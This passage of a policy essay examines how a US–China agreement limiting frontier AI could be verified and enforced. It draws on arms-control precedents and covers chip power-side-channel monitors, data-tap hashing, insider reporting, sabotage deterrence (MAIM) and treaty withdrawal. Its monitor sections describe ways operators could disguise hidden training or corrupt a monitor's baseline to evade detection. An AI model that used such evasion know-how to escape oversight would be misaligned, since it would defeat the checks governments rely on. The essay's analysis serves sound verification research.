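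That would be efficient, but it could make Beijing see the methods as American surveillance. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chips, and cited calls in Washington for location tracking. Under a treaty, American chips would have to undergo the same checks, and China would need to help run the servers that carry them out.

### Inspectors at the gate

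The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how much access rivals will sometimes allow. By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. Each country could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and fewer later.

The hardest place to check was a factory at Votkinsk, in Russia. It had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and still made a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. Up to 30 American inspectors lived there and watched the gate around the clock, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans could X-ray only part of each large container that came out, which was enough to tell the two missiles apart without revealing the full design of the permitted one.

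Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of having tested a banned missile, it relied on intelligence. The treaty collapsed five years later.

A guard at the gate of a data center could count the chips that go in and out but couldn't tell what they compute. Human inspectors who visit the site can compare serial numbers with the chip accounts, look for rooms that the plans don't show, and check the seals on monitoring equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as possible now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

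Inspectors also need the right to inspect sites that a government hasn't declared. Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material, much of it at the Tuwaitha research center, and reported nothing wrong. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret weapons program. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, in buildings that earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq had also been enriching uranium with an electromagnetic method that the United States had abandoned as inefficient after the Second World War, so few outsiders were looking for it.

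The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it has to report much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of key equipment. It also has to admit inspectors to more places, usually with a day's notice and sometimes with only two hours'. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, so a state that is hiding nuclear activities can decline it. An AI agreement should include equivalent rights from the beginning, because a party that wants to add them later will need everyone else's consent.

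*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers each of the agency's methods as a possible model for AI. At least one has no obvious counterpart. Nuclear inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to look for uranium particles, which can survive a careful cleaning, but a training run leaves no such residue once someone has wiped the chips' memory.

### Sealed monitors

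Inspectors could install sensors to monitor chips when they can't be present. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the current in five-second stretches while the chip trained and ran 17 publicly available models and did 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. A program that analyzed the recordings could distinguish training, ordinary use and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models whose recordings weren't used to develop it. Training is recognizable mostly because regular updates to the model's weights change the current in a distinctive way.

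They also tried four ways of disguising training. The program still detected at least 99 percent of the training disguised in three of these ways. For the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 percent, depending on the model. Adding a rule raised that figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which would hold back even a cheat who escaped detection. However, the study covered only one chip and four disguises, and a government would have years to invent better ones.

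Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the reverse approach on the same kind of chip. He recorded what permitted work looks like and had a program flag everything else, so the program needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

One false alarm is too few to establish a rate. But if every chip at a 29,000-chip site produced false alarms that often, inspectors would get about 3,300 an hour. They would have to ignore single alarms and look for many chips raising alarms together, as might happen if the chips were jointly training a model.

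The recording of permitted work is the weak point. Kimpson found that if the operator corrupts it, the monitor can miss hidden training without showing signs of a fault. Inspectors can test the monitor on known training runs, which exposes some of these failures but not all. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the monitor.

Measuring how much computing took place is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a power meter alone sets only a weak limit on hidden computing, because some calculations take far more energy than others. On the A100, an older Nvidia chip, they could not rule out hidden work as large as the chip's entire declared capacity. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work under known conditions, the maximum hidden work fell to about 6 percent in the best case.

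At the 29,000-chip site, six percent is the work of about 1,700 chips, if the result for one chip holds for all of them. A cheater could therefore hide more computing inside this large declared site than the entire 1,070-chip site could do.

Another kind of monitor would track data instead of electricity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device placed on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The device computes a hash of all the data passing through it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal their contents. Inspectors receive only the hashes, but they can later select some and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that the data fit the declared work. If an operator had falsified one record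 in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing the falsification.

Neither side has to trust a processor that the other built. A passive splitter in the optical fiber gives the operator an exact copy of what goes to the inspectors. The device wouldn't prevent hidden work, but it would make the results hard to get out of the building. That is a real obstacle to selling a forbidden model or deploying it elsewhere, but a smaller one to using it on site for research and sending out only a few conclusions. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but their paper is a specification, and nobody has yet tested the device against a determined state.

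### Proving what a chip computed

Baker and colleagues think the clearest evidence would come from the chips themselves. Each chip could run only approved basic software and sign a certificate for each job, stating which model, program and data it used. But they doubt that today's chips are secure enough, since even researchers with small budgets have broken similar protections. A hardware flaw usually lasts for the life of the chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chinese and American inspectors would also have to trust chips designed in the other's country.

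Inspectors could instead repeat part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches and compare the results with the saved copies. A match shows that the declared training happened, but inspectors would also have to measure the site's total computing to check that nothing else did.

Repeating the work requires loading the developer's secret model and data onto a computer that the inspectors trust. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster" that the inspectors would supply, secure and operate, while the inspected country would control everything that leaves the room, perhaps allowing only the word "pass" or "fail." Like the partial X-ray at Votkinsk, this arrangement would give each side the answer it needs and as little else as possible. It would also let governments check compliance without learning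 how close the race is.

Companies have begun to build some of this verification technology. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is developing a pilot system that repeats work on a rack of H200 chips with taps on its network cables. Amodo reports that a startup called Lucid Computing runs racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures. These are the builders' own descriptions. The published failures will probably be more useful evidence, because a method needs testing by people other than its inventors.

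### Insiders and the Soviet germ program

People can reveal a site of any size without new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, according to Baker and colleagues. If 50 people know about a violation and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent. With ten people, the chance is 18 percent, and fewer people will need to know as AI systems take over research.

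The Soviet biological weapons program shows how badly such a calculation can go wrong. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but provided for no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its program under the cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat.

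In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the laboratory but couldn't prove it was the source, partly because a laboratory that makes weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons program became clear to Western governments only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

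The program employed tens of thousands of people. If each of 30,000 employees had had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it each year, someone would almost certainly have done so in the first year, but it took about 15 years. The employees' chances were not independent, because the same secret police watched all of them, most knew only their own part, and many believed that the Americans were doing the same.

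Baker and colleagues propose that employees meet inspectors regularly and in person, and that they be able to report anonymously and be rewarded for it. That would help, but neither Beijing nor Washington seems likely to let foreign officials question a military laboratory's staff in private. Interviews require less of employees, because inspectors can compare their answers even if no one intends to reveal anything. They may also frighten honest employees, so both sides would have to agree on a narrow list of questions.

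Intelligence agencies can follow payments, intercept messages and recruit sources without anyone's permission, and for the 1.5 MW site they may be the best option after chip accounts. But a government often can't show its evidence to others without exposing the source, and the accused state can dismiss a claim that nobody else can check. Intelligence is therefore most useful for deciding where inspectors should look.

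Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would endanger commercial and defense secrets without catching determined cheats. Both objections will come up again in negotiations over AI.

### Whether verification can keep up

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed optimistic case, concluding that states could verify rules on computing in data centers "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. States would install simple, single-purpose devices in data centers and build a facility that both sides have checked, where computers could test secret material without revealing it. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that such tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

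Harack and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make verification difficult. They assumed that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. They rate rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, while their rating for rules on AI in weapons improves only from "very limited" to "limited." The American and Chinese pledges on military AI would probably fall into the weapons category.

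Koopmanschap and Barten are more worried about undeclared sites. They expect monitoring at known sites and tracking of new chips to remain fairly effective as forbidden projects shrink, but not the search for hidden sites. If that search fails, they write, the system monitors "only the compute that actors choose to show." Baker and colleagues partly agree, as they doubt that any system can keep a given capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to gain time for building defenses.

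The optimists and skeptics disagree less than it seems, because the optimists are mostly discussing known data centers and the skeptics hidden ones. Both could be right, in which case inspectors would get steadily better at checking declared sites while cheats moved to small undeclared ones. Much then depends on whether governments register existing chips before they have perfect monitors. If they start the register while a dangerous project still needs 40 MW, a later project that needs only 1.5 MW will have trouble finding unregistered chips. If they wait five years for perfect monitors, the chips for hundreds of small sites may already be untraceable.

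An early chip register wouldn't need a treaty, because each government could start one for its own territory and compare totals with the other later. The registers would contain errors, so the governments would have to decide how large a discrepancy to tolerate before treating it as a breach. A gap of 1,070 chips is about 0.005 percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's count, far smaller than the errors expected from ordinary bookkeeping.

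Registers and location checks would also not cover consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten exclude from their analysis and Shavit deliberately left out. Millions of people own such cards, which no government tracks. If methods improve until a few thousand consumer cards in a warehouse can train a dangerous model, neither chip accounts nor satellites will detect the project, and the other parties will learn of it only from an insider or a spy.

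## Handling violations, withdrawal and approval at home

If inspectors find that a thousand registered chips are missing, the other parties have to decide whether someone has cheated and, if so, respond before the violator can finish an AI system that would give it a decisive advantage.

### From suspicion to response

A government that suspects a violation would normally start by asking about it privately, because the cause may be a clerical error and a public accusation is hard to take back. If the answer is unconvincing, the government can demand a challenge inspection (a short-notice search of a site it chooses), complain to a joint commission, cut off chip supplies, impose sanctions and finally resume its own development. Existing agreements give some idea of how long each step takes.

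| Step | Likely time | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | Up to 10 days | The deadline for a reply under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Challenge inspection | About 5 days to get in, 3.5 days on site, 30 days for the final report | The same convention |
| Joint commission | Months or years | The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years |
| Loss of chip supplies | Days to order, months or years to take effect | Washington gave three days' notice of its November 2026 chip rule |
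| Sanctions | 30 days or more to impose, often years to take effect | The return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 |
| Resumed development | About 100 days for a large training run | Assumes that chips and staff are ready |

No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997, partly because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser. An AI agreement could avoid this by giving each side a yearly quota of searches it can request without giving a reason.

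The query, inspection, commission and sanctions take about 139 days if a government takes these steps in order and allows 60 days for the commission. Adding a large training run brings the total to about 239 days, or nearly eight months.

That may be too slow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it starts after two years, it needs only 5.74 months (about 175 days). In the model, both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. After two years, the follower has 16 times as much as it started with, which makes its research about four times as fast.

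A shorter window calls for more intensive monitoring. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a breakout within 12 months, inspectors need a constant monthly chance of about 13 percent. To do so within 5.74 months, they need about 24 percent. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost delays that point to 31.8 months, still well short of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed. Gan presents these figures as a scenario, not an estimate. But if a treaty lets the stock of chips grow during a halt, its parties should expect the time they have to respond to shrink, which is a reason to limit new chips too.

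Governments can save time by overlapping the steps. If the accuser demanded an inspection on the first day, acted on preliminary findings after 12 days and then immediately started a 100-day training run, it would have a new model after 112 days. With a 175-day window, that leaves 63 days to notice the breakout before demanding the inspection.

Penalties can also take effect without a vote. A commission with only American and Chinese members can't convict either country, and Baruch's demand for punishment without a veto helped defeat the 1946 plan. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any party could report a serious breach to the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions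 returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognize them.

Washington and Beijing could adapt this to trade. American licenses for chips and Chinese licenses for rare earths could expire every three months unless both governments confirmed that the agreement was working. But cutting off chips would do little against a country that already had enough for its forbidden project, so the threat to resume development would still matter most.

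### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang described a harsher response. They expect that a state would disable a rival's superintelligence project before it was finished, because the state's survival would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. Since every government could foresee this, none should dare to attempt such a project. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear attacker expects to be destroyed in retaliation, but MAIM relies on stopping the project before it is finished.

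The attacks would escalate in stages, which gives the rival several chances to back down:

- covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run
- open cyberattacks on the project
- physical attacks on its data centers
- broader hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI

To make the standoff more stable, the paper recommends that governments explain these stages in advance, build data centers far from cities and let each other see what happens inside them.

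Critics first ask what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as the trigger. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis objects that this is about the last moment when anyone could react. Progress toward it is also gradual, so a rival could advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. For example, AI has been leading a rising share of Anthropic's research, and no particular percentage is an obvious trigger.

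Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections have automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is limited because outsiders can't easily see how much of a laboratory's research is automated, whereas both sides can see a blackout caused by a cyberattack.

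Jason Ross Arnold's main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is this lack of visibility. A government might mistake a stockpile of chips for a breakout when its rival was only building a national cloud service. It might also miss a new method that needs few chips, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. More spying would help, but the same spies could steal the research.

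An invented example shows how serious false alarms could be. Suppose a rival has a 5 percent chance of attempting a breakout in a given year. Intelligence agencies would detect 90 percent of real attempts, but would also wrongly report one in 5 percent of the years without an attempt. If a government attacked after every alarm, slightly more than half of its attacks would be against a rival that had made no attempt.

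Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened government might attack even without MAIM. But a declared policy of sabotage would give its armed forces plans and a reason to use them, which could make a mistaken attack more likely.

Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Abecassis notes that the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11 percent of a project's chips, a 100-day training run would take about 112 days. Developers can also resume training from a copy of the model saved before the attack. In war games Abecassis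 has seen, sabotage by both countries slowed AI development but never halted it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, and that a powerful state could block chip supply chains for months or years. A project would also lose time and money protecting itself. Sabotage therefore seems most useful against large, known sites. It has the same weakness as satellites against a small hidden site, because a state has to find the site before it can attack it.

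The target might also strike back. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the first Trump administration's nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk nuclear war. Mazarr and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja regard sabotage as self-defense against a bid for total power, but the target's response depends on whether it agrees. If projects became resistant to cyberattack, missiles would be the only threat left, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

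Mazarr proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each make its own society more resilient. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment when one side could dominate. If he is wrong, resilience may not be enough.

### Whether sabotage helps a treaty

The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty, because each state acts alone. Hendrycks and Khoja see it as a step toward one, since wary rivals would accept a halt only if someone could detect and stop violations. Abecassis finds part of this circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspection rights, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat.

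A treaty could solve much of the trigger problem. If the parties have agreed to register every large group of chips, they can all recognize an unregistered site as a violation. MIRI's essay recommends early triggers of this kind, based on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centers. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows the parties to impose sanctions and visa bans, and to disrupt superintelligence projects if needed.

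However, a state threatened with attack may stop cooperating with inspectors. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium. A government that fears attack also has a reason to leave data centers off a register, because an attacker could use the register to choose targets.

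In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992, even when relations were very bad. An AI treaty could similarly protect declared sites from sabotage if they admit inspectors, and leave undeclared sites unprotected. The threat of sabotage would then give states a reason to declare their sites. If states relied on sabotage instead of a treaty, each government would have to decide alone, on uncertain evidence, when to start a conflict.

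### Leaving an agreement or letting it expire

Most arms control treaties let a party leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. Without such a clause, a cautious government might never join. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) as perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement. START had a 15-year term and required six months' notice of withdrawal.

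President George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defenses. He wanted defenses against terrorists and hostile states such as North Korea. The treaty ended in June 2002, and the next day Russia renounced START II, a 1993 arms treaty that had never taken effect. The two countries had signed a shorter treaty on warheads three weeks earlier, so arms control didn't collapse. The withdrawal did more damage in the longer term. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to it.

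In February 2019 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles and stopped observing it. Russia then stopped observing it too. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. The United States had begun research on such missiles in 2017, which the treaty allowed.

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had known the date since 2021, when they used the only extension the treaty allowed. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the limits. Putin later offered to observe the limits for another year, but the two governments did not agree on an extension, and Trump promised a better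 deal, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Трамп рассказал о диалоге с Россией и Китаем*.

That deal is still distant. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement had no timetable and did not mention an arms reduction deal, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. Trump told Reuters that limiting nuclear arms was "a very hard thing for me as a president to do", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*.

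The main obstacle to nuclear arms control among China, the United States and Russia is the difference in the size of their arsenals. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* reports that China has more than 600 warheads, that the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, and that Beijing wants the other two to make large cuts first. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) reports that Beijing has rejected three-way talks since 2019 and instead proposes a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In AI talks, the side that is behind may likewise refuse limits that would preserve the other side's lead.

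A six-month notice period could be too short for an AI agreement. After a two-year pause, the follower in Gan's analysis could give notice, secretly restart development the same day, and reach the frozen frontier before the six months ended. A year would be safer, provided that inspectors stayed until the last day and the chips stayed sealed.

Drafters should also decide what happens if a state suspends its notice of withdrawal. In March 1993, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003, it claimed that it needed to wait only one more day. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring a state that suspends its withdrawal to give full notice again if it later decides to leave. The treaty could also keep its limits in force until the parties agree to replace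 them, because New START shows that a known expiry date doesn't guarantee a successor treaty.

### Getting the agreement through at home

An American president who doubts that two-thirds of the Senate would approve a treaty can conclude an executive agreement instead. Such an agreement can rest on the president's authority alone or have the approval of a majority in both houses of Congress, as the SALT I limits did. A 1961 law requires a treaty or legislation for any agreement that limits American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Lawyers could argue about whether the law covers limits on commercial AI models, but a general limit would probably affect military models too.

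SALT II shows how events can stop a treaty before the Senate votes. Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. It would have limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers at first, and later to 2,250. Critics doubted that Washington could verify it, partly because the Iranian revolution had closed US listening posts that tracked Soviet missile tests. That summer a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba delayed the Senate's work. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, Carter asked the Senate to postpone the treaty, and the Senate never voted on it.

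Both governments still largely observed the limits for several years. President Reagan, who had called the treaty fatally flawed, abandoned the limits in 1986. An unratified agreement can therefore restrain two states for a while, but it depends on each new president's willingness to observe it.

Even a treaty that wins Senate approval takes time and concessions. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, more than eight months after it was signed. By then the Obama administration had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. Senators might similarly demand more money for military AI before accepting limits on civilian developers. A president can usually withdraw from a treaty in force without another Senate vote, so two-thirds support doesn't make it permanent.

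Approval by the state is only the first step, because the treaty also has to bind private companies.

| | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate, or majorities in both houses for an executive agreement | The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | The government, unless the House of Commons objects |
| What binds companies | An act of Congress and agency rules | A national law or cabinet regulation | An Act of Parliament |
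| Main gap | No federal law limits training | The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt systems that the public can't use | The AI Security Institute can't compel developers to cooperate |

Putting a treaty into effect at home can take years. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass a law to carry it out until October 1998, and inspections of American chemical companies did not begin until 2000. That law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A president could use a similar exemption for AI to block inspections of the sites that China most wants to see.

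An American law on AI limits would need to make companies register chips and large training runs, give an agency power to stop a run, and admit foreign inspectors under warrants that satisfy the Constitution. It would also have to cover subsidiaries and computing power rented abroad. Fines alone might not deter a company that expected to win the race, so the agency should also be able to seize chips. A ban on research would be harder to defend in court, because a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

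Congress could save time by putting these powers in the same bill that approves an executive agreement. A majority in both houses could then accept the international limit and bind the companies at the same time, though the bill would probably need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster.

Beijing can act faster. It issued regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. It would have to extend its AI rules, which cover services offered to the public, to development inside companies, and name an agency with access to the companies' most advanced models. Officials could also give companies private instructions, but foreign governments couldn't check those, so Washington should ask for a published regulation with stated penalties.

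Neither country's rules for companies would automatically cover its armed forces or intelligence agencies. Those would need separate orders, from the president in the United States and, in China, from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Without those orders, a company that couldn't legally train a model might do it under a military contract.

### Signs that an agreement is failing

A late declaration usually means an office is short of staff. Lateness is more worrying if the delays get longer, or if a government reports on time about old data centers but late about new ones. The parties should publish the date each declaration arrives, so that people outside the two delegations can see any pattern.

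Refused visits are more serious, particularly if a state keeps refusing after its original reason no longer applies. The pandemic was a good reason to stop New START inspections in 2020, but not to keep them suspended in late 2022, when Russia postponed the meeting that was supposed to restart them. Three months later, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. An AI agreement could require a state that refuses a visit to provide a substitute within days, such as a live video tour or a visit to a different site.

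Disputes over definitions are normal in the first year, when neither side has applied the text to real cases. Later, they are a bad sign if one government keeps proposing interpretations of the text that would permit something it has already built. For AI, the most likely disputes are over whether a project counts as safety research and whether using chips to generate a model's practice attempts counts as training the model or only running it.

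A government may also rebuild its capacity to leave in ways the treaty permits. It could build data center halls with power and cooling but no chips, keep a training team together on a minor project, or write the code for a much larger training run than the treaty allows. Similar legal preparation allowed the United States to test a missile 16 days after the INF Treaty ended. Inspectors can estimate how many days a country would need to start a forbidden run if it left tomorrow. If that estimate falls from 200 days to 20, the other parties have good reason to ask why, even if every declaration is accurate.
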